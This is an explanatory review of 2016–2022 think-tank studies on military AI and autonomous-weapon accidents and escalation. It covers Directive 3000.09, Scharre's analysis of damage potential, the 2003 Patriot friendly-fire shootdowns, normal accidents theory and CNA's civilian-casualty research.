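# Think-tank analyses of military AI accidents and escalation, 2016–2022

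## Who wrote these analyses, who paid for them, and the terms they used

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers at four American policy institutes published studies of how military artificial intelligence (AI) might fail, who might die as a result, and how a failure or a mistaken belief about a rival's AI might start or widen a war. The institutes were the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the RAND Corporation, CNA, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

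Automation in weapons dates back at least to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defenses that could shoot down incoming rockets or missiles without a person approving each shot. The public dispute came later, when activists from 54 organizations launched a campaign against "killer robots" and, in May 2014, governments held their first talks on the subject at the United Nations.

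Much of that quarrel concerned law and morality, but the institutes' analysts were more interested in safety. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) set aside the legal and moral questions and assumed that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully in at least some places, so that he could examine the risk of losing control of them. Lewis (2019) was still complaining in *AI Safety* that safety could look like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics" in the Defense Department.

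### The institutes and their money

CNAS is a private think tank in Washington that works mostly on defense and foreign policy. Paul Scharre ran its program on the future of warfare. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private charity, paid for his 2016 study, which he wrote for officials deciding whether to build autonomous weapons and commanders who would be accountable for using them. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the study's conclusions are his own.

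The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 inside Georgetown's school of foreign service. The university announced it in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's record of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the funder's interest went well beyond weapons. CSET later reported another $42 million from the same source, which took its total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Its ties to government came more through people and research questions than through contracts. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had led the intelligence agencies' research organization (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security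 Policy Think Tank*). Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, the research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from the staff's ideas.

CNA is much closer to the military. It is a nonprofit in Arlington, Virginia, and its main part, the Center for Naval Analyses, grew out of a group of civilian scientists who helped the Navy fight German submarines in 1942. CNA places analysts inside military commands around the world. The center is a federally funded research and development center, a type the military began creating in the 1940s and 1950s to get long-term expert help from outside the civil service. CNA counted 42 such centers in 2021. Each has a long contract with a sponsoring agency and has access to government data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it may not compete for other federal requests for proposals, do more than a little commercial work, or make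 or sell products that the government uses. Only nonprofits may run the Defense Department's centers.

The Navy paid for CNA's work on AI through one standing contract. The 2019 safety plan lists a branch of the Chief of Naval Operations' staff as its sponsor, and *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists the Office of Naval Research. Both studies give the number of the budget line that funds the center as a whole, for which the Department of the Navy requested about $44 million for 2018. Both also state that the opinions are CNA's and not necessarily the sponsor's.

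RAND, also a nonprofit, does both government-funded and independently funded research. It runs federally funded centers, and much of its military work starts from a client's needs. One RAND study of military AI, for example, set out to learn, among other things, how the Air Force could get the most from the technology while limiting the risks. By contrast, gifts from RAND's supporters and RAND's own operating income paid for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). The Defense Department did not commission the paper, though people from the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense attended one of the three workshops behind it.

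Who paid for a study matters mostly because it affects who reads it. A commissioned study has an audience from the start, since somebody in the sponsoring office wants an answer. In Physics Today's *Physics and physicists at the Center for Naval Analyses*, an analyst one year into the job describes briefings with admirals and research that affected decisions within months. The public may see such work later or not at all; Stumborg and colleagues mention that their sponsors agreed to release the study. A self-funded paper is public from the start, and its authors have to find readers, but they can choose a question that no single office is responsible for. The recommendations reflect this difference. Lewis tells the Navy to convene a board, run experiments and put somebody in charge of AI risk. Geist and Lohn call on all the nuclear powers to build institutions that limit nuclear risk, and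 say they hope to begin a discussion.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Analysts usually define an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. They take this definition from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. The definition depends on the person's role in the decision, not on how intelligent the machine is, and analysts sort that role into three arrangements.

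A thermostat can illustrate all three terms. If it detects that the house is cold but needs someone's approval to turn on the heating, the human is in the loop. If it turns on the heating by itself while the owner is in the room and able to switch it off, the human is on the loop. If the owner is away for a week and finds out only on returning whether the thermostat worked properly, the human is out of the loop (this last example is Scharre's own). The same thermostat could be used in the last two cases, which differ in whether the owner is there to supervise it.

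When a pilot fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft, the human is in the loop because the pilot chose the target, even though nobody can call the missile back. The American Aegis and Patriot air defenses have modes that put the human on the loop, in which they can fire at incoming missiles on their own while a crew watches. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may be too slow to stop a wrong shot and may only be able to stop the next one. Their main example of a human out of the loop is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar that fits its instructions.

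The Harpy is a useful case because it differs from a homing missile in how long it flies and how much area it covers, while its sensor need not be any more advanced. It can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. An American missile that also attacks radars flies for about four and a half minutes, so whoever fires it has to know of a specific radar first.

Scharre and Horowitz also caution that it makes little sense to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, steers itself, but the passenger picks the destination. By the same reasoning, a missile that learns to fly around obstacles is only semi-autonomous if a person chooses what it hits.

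Machine learning is separate from autonomy, though the word "autonomous" often blurs the two. A mechanical thermostat reacts to temperature, and a programmable one follows rules that somebody typed in. A learning thermostat works out a schedule from what the household does, and nobody can tell what it will do just by reading its code. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit them. It can then handle new cases that resemble the examples, often very well, but it may fail on others, and it can be hard to tell in advance which. An enemy can also tamper with the examples or craft inputs that fool the finished system.

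Engineers call a system brittle when it fails badly outside expected conditions, a problem older than machine learning. Scharre's example is an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m., which does exactly what its owner told it to do. Much of the worry in these studies would therefore apply even to weapons without machine learning. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) starts instead from modern machine learning and its spread through ordinary life.

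### Malfunction, provocation and misjudgment

The studies tend to mention accidents and escalation together. Lewis lists civilian casualties, fratricide (killing one's own side) and accidental escalation as safety issues, and Scharre gives nearly the same list. This grouping works as a list of bad outcomes but not as a guide to causes, because the three dangers call for different remedies.

One risk is malfunction, meaning the system does something its operators did not intend. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Better design and testing help, as does having a person with the time and authority to question the system's output.

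Another risk is provocation, where a system causes trouble because it works. The leading example in Geist and Lohn is software that could find and track an enemy's nuclear missile launchers. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may turn to strange new weapons to keep it, and more thorough testing of the software would not reassure that state. Geist and Lohn see Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge warhead that Russia revealed in 2015, as such a response to Russian worries about American targeting and missile defense.

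The remaining danger is that a leader will misjudge what AI can do. Geist and Lohn write that the tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A rival who never sees its trial results could fear it even if it failed every trial. A leader can also overestimate their own side's software and rely on it before it is ready. The remedy is better information, which is hard to get because states keep the performance of their weapons secret.

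Geist and Lohn draw much the same distinction when they separate AI's actual capabilities, its perceived capabilities, and its premature or faulty use. A real crisis could involve more than one of these. If a president followed bad advice from a program, for example, the program would have malfunctioned and the president would have trusted it too much.

### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive mainly required that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". It did not ban autonomous weapons or require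 that a human always be in the loop.

The Department of Defense's engineering demands were more concrete. It required realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after software changes. A weapon had to finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask a human before continuing. Trained operators had to be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions off. These requirements were meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The definition of failure included human error, jamming, hacking and surprises on the battlefield, as well as bugs.

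Three uses could go through the normal approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon sat on an unmanned vehicle and lost its communications link, it could not go on to pick new targets.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend manned bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they do not select humans as targets.
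- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment.

Any other weapon needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive most of the conditions for that approval, but never the legal review. The requirement looks strict, but it was still untested in December 2021, when Stumborg and colleagues wrote that no weapon needing this approval had been put forward.

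Nearly all of this concerns malfunction. The directive excluded cyber operations and unarmed drones, which could include those that search for missile launchers. A program that only advises leaders on whether to escalate is hardly a "weapon system". The directive therefore left others to consider provocation and misjudgment. The 2012 text remained the basic policy until the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it.

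### The studies by date

- February 2016: CNAS, Scharre on autonomous weapons and operational risk.
- September 2017: CNA, Lewis's *Insights for the Third Offset* (2017), on autonomy and AI in military operations.
- 2018: RAND, Geist and Lohn on AI and nuclear war.
- April 2018: CNA (2018), a report in which Lewis calls human control over targeting "too narrow" a safeguard for civilians.
- August 2018: CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018).
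- 2018 to 2022: CNAS, several papers on accidents as a danger that rivals share.
- September 2019: CNA, Lewis's safety plan for the Navy, with a revised version in October.
- 2020: RAND, a wargame with autonomous forces.
- July 2021: CSET, Arnold and Toner on AI accidents.
- December 2021: CNA, Stumborg and colleagues on handing decisions to machines.

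## The 2016 CNAS report on autonomous weapons that fail

The 2012 directive told weapon designers to make unintended engagements rare. Scharre, who had helped shape that policy at the Pentagon, asked in 2016 how much damage one could do if it happened anyway. Throughout the study he compares an autonomous weapon with a similar weapon that waits for a person to approve each target. He assumes that both work nearly all the time, and he argues that the autonomous one can do far more harm when it fails. (He leaves artificial general intelligence to a footnote.)

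Markoff (2016) covered the study's release in the New York Times article *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, writing that such weapons "could be uncontrollable in real-world environments". Scharre's claim is a bit narrower. He thinks it is a mistake to call complex autonomous systems unpredictable, because their operators may predict them very well in most conditions. But nobody can check every condition, so nobody knows exactly which ones will cause the systems to stop behaving well.

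### Damage potential

Scharre counts any departure from the operator's intentions as a loss of control, whether the machine is broken or just brittle. To stay in control, operators have to know where the system will go wrong, so they can avoid using it there, and be able to step in when it goes wrong anyway. Risk, in his account, combines the probability of losing control with the consequences.

Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it. It depends partly on the task and the setting, so a self-driving car is more dangerous among pedestrians than on a closed track. It also depends on how much time a person has to intervene. A brake gives an attentive passenger real control over a car creeping along a street, but on a fast, crowded highway it gives "merely the illusion of control". For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of attack, the amount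 of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel. He offers no formula for combining these factors, so the idea works best for comparing weapons that differ in only one or two respects.

An armed force would own many copies of a weapon, all running the same software. If a flaw makes one of them attack friendly trucks, the others will probably do the same in the same conditions, so a commander has to account for the damage that all of them could do at once. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same one. Much of his argument depends on this difference, which is why he can grant that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a person and still call it more dangerous.

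Scharre thinks testing can lower the probability of failure but never to zero. Programmers typically leave 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, and the most rigorous testing has cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but it had only about 500,000 lines to check and used teams of engineers to do it. Some failures also come from ordinary conditions that nobody thought to test. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down.

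Neural networks, a kind of machine learning, make behavior even harder to predict. Researchers found that one such program, generally about as good as people at naming objects, identified animals with more than 99.6 percent confidence in images that looked like static. All image classifiers make some mistakes, but this one worries Scharre because no human would make it, so no human operator would anticipate it.

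### Four ways to attack a radar

To show how much the person's role matters, Scharre compares four weapons that use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The Harpy and the HARM, an American missile with a much shorter flight, both exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return afterwards. He then supposes that all four have the same flaw, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

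| Weapon | Who picks the target | Time in the air | What the flaw could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each Harpy in the air, over a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person, for each missile | Hours | One wrong target at a time, with a chance to stop in between |
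| Drone that does not ask | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

A HARM must be aimed at a known radar, so the person firing it can notice if that radar is in the middle of a town. A person launching a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars in the general area is acceptable. If something goes wrong, both can stop launching, but Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall and can search for targets for hours.

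The two drones are the more useful comparison because they have the same range and missiles. One sends a controller a picture of each target and waits for approval. If the controller approves a wrong target, the drone destroys it, but the controller can learn from the mistake before the next request arrives. The other drone attacks without approval, so it can keep hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

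A drone that can return raises a further problem, because commanders might send it to patrol a tense border before any fighting has started. Launching a Harpy, which cannot return, is already a decision to attack. If the drone is armed and free to choose its own targets, it could correctly identify an enemy radar, attack it and start a war that nobody had ordered.

The comparison depends on the controller noticing that something is wrong. Scharre concedes this in a footnote, where he assumes the operator has enough information to make a real decision and isn't just giving "pro forma approval". His main example shows how easily this assumption can fail.

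### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it, while in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the history of the automatic mode. Hawley was an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years. Engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built to fight incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without success.

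During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but their crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, such as the HARM, which home in on radars.

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March (Scharre gives 24 March), a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened. A Patriot battery's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The classification rules were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery then sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had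 probably lost power without any warning to the crew. A simpler backup code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado jet. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed if the crew had waited. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

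Scharre lists three safeguards that failed together: the computer's identification, the coded reply and the operator. Researchers call the operator's failure automation bias, an unwarranted trust in what a machine reports. According to the British inquiry, the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Within two days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone. Commanders had meanwhile ordered the launchers into standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. Pilots remained nervous. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 Hornet pilot, listed American Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003). A Patriot shot him down and killed him near Karbala on 2 April.

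In Hawley's account of White's death, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush, and the first available launcher fired. Scharre tells the same story and adds that investigators never learned why the missile homed in on the Hornet. The plane may have been nearby when the missile's own sensor switched on.

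Central Command's summary does not mention a phantom missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which agreed. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the others more confident, and the center ordered two missiles fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, also wrote that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Phantom tracks did appear in that war, however. In an account kept by the AI Incident Database, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. The Board said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, so the question may never be settled.

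Scharre treats the Hornet shootdown as a freak event that probably would not have happened again. If Central Command was right, Patriot units fired on two friendly planes in eleven days because they mistook both for missiles, which looks much more like a flaw that could repeat. This would support his fear of repeated errors, but it would count against his claim that different people make different mistakes, since three groups made the same one and convinced each other of it. The groups shared their training and much of their equipment, much as copies of a weapon share software.

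### How a rare error becomes likely

Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their 11 engagements were against their own side. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in range of some 60 Patriot batteries, or 20,500 flights for each aircraft shot down. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

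An invented example, which comes from neither Scharre nor the Board, makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose that each time a battery sees a friendly aircraft there is one chance in a million that it will shoot it down. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of encounters, the probability of at least one shootdown is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For one million encounters, the formula gives a 63 percent chance of losing at least one plane. If each of the 41,000 flights had passed each of the 60 batteries once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters and a 91 percent chance. With five million encounters, the chance is over 99 percent. These percentages are rough because the formula treats the encounters as independent, but a plane whose identification equipment has failed is in danger from every battery it passes, while most planes are in hardly any danger. Still, testers would have to run millions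 of trials to have a good chance of seeing such an error even once.

Scharre makes a similar point with a higher error rate. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 encounters would attack friendly forces hundreds of times over millions of encounters, yet officials might reasonably approve it if they heard that tests had shown it to be 99.99 percent safe.

### Normal accidents

Scharre uses Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to explain why such failures keep happening. Perrow studied systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before people can step in. He argued that a serious accident in such a system is unlikely on any given day but inevitable over a long enough time.

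The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, who had about 2,000 alarms in their control room, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

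Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot cases, and the British inquiry partly supports him. It listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, from the broad classification rules to the aircraft's route home. But several of these problems were already known. The Defense Science Board observed that the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Hawley calls the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". Perrow's theory concerns combinations of failures that nobody could have predicted, but much of what went wrong in 2003 seems closer to neglect, a more hopeful diagnosis because an army can do something about it.

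Another school of thought holds that some organizations, known as high-reliability organizations, run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Their people are highly trained, think constantly about how things might fail, and study near-accidents as closely as real ones. Scharre discusses the idea in his tenth chapter and gives the American submarine force as an example. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up a program called SUBSAFE to control design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, the USS *Scorpion*, which the program had not certified.

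He doubts that autonomous weapons could have a similar record. Submariners are a small and unusual community, the Soviet and Russian submarine fleet has had far more accidents, and he thinks it would be "effectively impossible" to hold many countries' forces to the same standard. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it depends on most armed forces taking too little care, whereas under Perrow's normal accident theory no amount of care can rule out accidents. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so it is consistent with a weapon that fails once in 500 years of use, which most commanders would gladly accept.

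SUBSAFE's record leaves out a major factor, an enemy trying to make the submarines fail, because it covers losses unrelated to combat.

### What an enemy adds

In war, enemies try to make each other's systems fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants the reactor to run safely. An enemy can hack the systems, feed them false data, or learn how they behave and exploit it, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking. Rivals also hide their software from each other, so neither side can test in advance how their systems will interact.

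The closest thing to an example is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. American regulators first concluded that a program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to this and to one another. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day, and outside researchers have found other contributing causes. Since the origin is disputed, the crash is weak evidence that surprising interactions between programs can start a disaster. Scharre's claims that automated trading made the crash worse and that nobody could have reacted in time are better supported. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers", which tripped more than 1,000 times on a single day in August 2015. They halt trading when prices fall too fast, but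 no outside authority can halt a war in this way.

The other danger is having to act quickly on poor information. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He thought that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles and that the new computer system had probably made an error, so he reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, gives more context, including the Korean airliner that Soviet forces had shot down a few weeks earlier.

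Had the missiles been real, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to respond. They could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had attacked, but Washington would have said no whether or not it had. Nobody knows how they would have reacted to a report of an attack. They might well have waited for more evidence, so the story does not prove that Petrov prevented a war. Petrov drew on his knowledge of how a real attack would probably look, which nobody had built into the machine. Scharre writes that a computer in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

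### Does a person in the loop limit the damage?

Scharre wants people and machines to share the work. He separates three jobs that a person may do in an attack: operating a weapon that cannot work alone, judging whether the attack is justified, and stopping it if something goes wrong. An American airman did all three within seconds over Serbia in April 1999. He was guiding a weapon toward a suspected radar using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field.

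Software can take over operating a weapon, and may do it better, while people still judge whether to fire and stop the weapon if something goes wrong. Scharre's model for this is C-RAM, a system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its software tracks the incoming shell and marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as off-limits. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to fire. Because every shot needs a new approval, the operator can stop the system after a mistake, which should keep the mistake from being repeated.

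The Patriot shootdowns are a problem for this view. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop both times. That isn't quite right for the Hornet by his own definitions, because he says the battery was in automatic mode. Still, people had a chance to prevent both shootdowns and didn't. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems and their operators, examines the Patriot cases alongside three others in which air defenses with people at the controls shot down airliners: an Iranian one in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020.

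Scharre replies that a fail-safe is meant to limit the damage and may not prevent the first error. Once the Patriot crews saw that something was wrong, they regained control and stopped the system, so the mistakes did not become mass fratricide. A Patriot that nobody could watch or halt might have repeated the Tornado error whenever the same conditions recurred.

This is plausible, but nobody can rerun the war without the operators to check. Planes making that kind of descent with failed identification equipment may have been rare, and Scharre does not estimate their number. The correction was also imperfect. If Hawley is right about the Hornet shootdown, the officer who gave the fatal order had misunderstood the precaution that commanders introduced after the Tornado was shot down.

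People did well in 2003 when they changed how the whole force used the Patriot within days of a disaster, working away from the console and with time to think. The crew that had to approve a shot in one minute, with little information and orders to trust the computer, contributed much less. The Patriot record is therefore stronger evidence for being able to shut a weapon down than for asking a person to approve each shot. Petrov did better than the Patriot crews, but he had his own reason to doubt the machine, and his training had not taught him to fire first.

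Scharre accepts that an operator's approval can become a formality, and he calls for training and a military culture that make operators exercise judgment. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, supported by new displays, software and training, but added that a heavy missile attack would require Patriot's largely automatic design. An army might then have to take the operator out of the decision in the kind of war the system was built for.

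### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

There is a serious case that autonomy would save lives. Scharre notes that autopilots have made flying safer, that human drivers kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, and that guided weapons have greatly reduced civilian deaths. He also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that it was too early to ban them.

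Whether fewer errors would mean less risk depends on how the errors are distributed. In another invented example, 1,000 crews each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a mistaken attack during a campaign. On average there will be one such attack, and there will almost never be more than five. Now replace the crews with 1,000 identical machines that share a flaw. The flaw has a one-in-2,000 chance of being triggered during the campaign, in which case every machine makes one mistaken attack. The average falls by half, to 0.5 attacks, but the bad case is now 1,000 attacks at once. Somebody who cares only about the average should choose the machines, but somebody who worries that 1,000 mistaken attacks could lose a battle or widen a war might prefer the crews.

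Scharre establishes that an autonomous weapon has a worse worst case, but he leaves open whether it would kill more people by mistake overall. He has no estimate of how often either kind of weapon would fail, and he couldn't have had one in 2016, when fully autonomous weapons hardly existed. A year later, in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) was still asking whether delegating targeting to machines would save lives or lead to more accidents.

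Scharre uses chess to argue for combining people and machines. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov started centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams were better than either people or computers alone, with the computer catching blunders and the person handling strategy.

Scharre retracts much of this in a footnote. He admits that in games where players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expects this to become true of slower games as computers improve, until people add nothing however long they have. Chess programs have become much stronger since then, which supports the footnote more than the chapter.

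This weakens Scharre's main argument less than it might seem, because chess is a poor model for it. He wants a human fail-safe for situations that the designers did not expect, and chess has hardly any, since its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. The remark about fast games does carry over, and Scharre himself applies it to automatic defenses against missiles and rockets.

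### His advice on managing the risk

The tenth chapter has more warnings than instructions, mainly that officials should distrust any estimate of accident risk, including their own. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. It lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*. Scharre suspects that something in the organization either distorted the managers' judgment or kept bad news from reaching them.

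Scharre then looks at armed forces' record with nuclear weapons, which they have every reason to handle carefully. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer led American officers to believe that a Soviet attack was under way. A faulty chip caused a similar alarm the next year. In 1995 Russian officers brought President Yeltsin the nuclear briefcase because of a Norwegian research rocket. In 2007 a B-52 flew across the United States carrying six nuclear weapons without its crew's knowledge. He infers that autonomous weapons would be harder to keep safe, because more countries could get them and their precision might make them look harmless. The false alarms can also be read as support for his fail-safe, since somebody caught each of them in time.

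For the weapons themselves, Scharre recommends the usual measures of better testing, training and computer security, and above all keeping a person in the loop wherever communications allow. Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do if an enemy jams the link. It can attack only targets that people have already approved ("fail-safe"), use limited force in its own defense ("fail-dangerous"), or hunt for new targets ("fail-deadly"). Scharre sees a clear use for supervised defenses against missiles and some use for limited self-defense. He is unsure that anyone needs fully autonomous weapons for attack, partly because short-range links that resist jamming could let a person in a nearby vehicle approve the targets. He thinks autonomous weapons aimed at people are of questionable use at best, since attackers on foot are slow enough for a human defender to decide whether to fire.

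Scharre takes from Perrow the rule that a country should weigh a system's potential for catastrophe against what it would lose by doing without the system, and should sometimes do without it. He writes that the military need for an autonomous weapon "must be quite high", but he does not say how to measure that need. He also asks governments to publish their policies and agree on common rules, because two countries' systems might otherwise react to each other and begin a "flash war" before anyone could stop it.

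## CNA's studies of AI safety for the Navy, 2017–2021

Scharre wanted a person to approve targets wherever communications allowed it. Larry Lewis, who directed CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence, thought such proposals put too much weight on the last few seconds before a shot. By 2018 he had spent more than 20 years studying civilian casualties and friendly fire for the military, according to a CNA news release (2018), and he knew of many cases in which a person had made the final decision and got it wrong.

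In 2017 Lewis applied this experience to the Third Offset, the Pentagon's plan to keep its lead over rivals through AI, autonomy and related technology. CNA argued that the armed forces could apply lessons from earlier operations even though much of the technology was new. Lewis later cited that study for a lesson about trust. Some troops in Iraq and Afghanistan kept using inferior weapons and surveillance systems after new equipment arrived because they already knew how the inferior systems behaved.

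### What the casualty records show

Lewis made the fullest use of the records in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), published in March 2018. He addressed it to the diplomats who had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for four years. He thought their talks were largely theoretical and that many of the diplomats assumed having a human decide to fire would solve the problem of risk to civilians.

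About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, meaning that soldiers aimed at civilians they believed were fighters. People often assume instead that civilians die in war because they are near a legitimate target. In one misidentification in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people apparently digging on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day that week, and one of the figures seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defense. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17, who had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles.

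Friendly fire accounted for 19 (17 percent) of the 109 American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. Lewis found that somebody in the force usually knew that the target was friendly, but the shooter never heard about it. Before an attack near Basra that March, however, two American pilots noticed something orange on a column of vehicles and wondered if it was a panel marking friendly forces. They asked their controller, who told them that no friendly forces were nearby. They decided the orange objects were rockets, attacked, and killed a British soldier. The pilots had checked before firing, as a person in the loop should, but they still fired because the controller's answer was wrong.

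The records also include a success in reducing civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The Afghan president asked in 2005 for fewer civilian casualties, but the new rules commanders issued in 2005, 2007 and 2008 did not stop the worst incidents. After American forces killed at least 26 civilians at Bala Balouk in May 2009, the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how the international force planned its operations. Planners positioned snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery and bombs. Surveillance crews spent more time learning about normal daily life in an area so that they would be less likely to mistake it for an attack. CNA reports that analysts reviewed several hundred incidents and recommended different changes for airstrikes, checkpoints, artillery and convoys.

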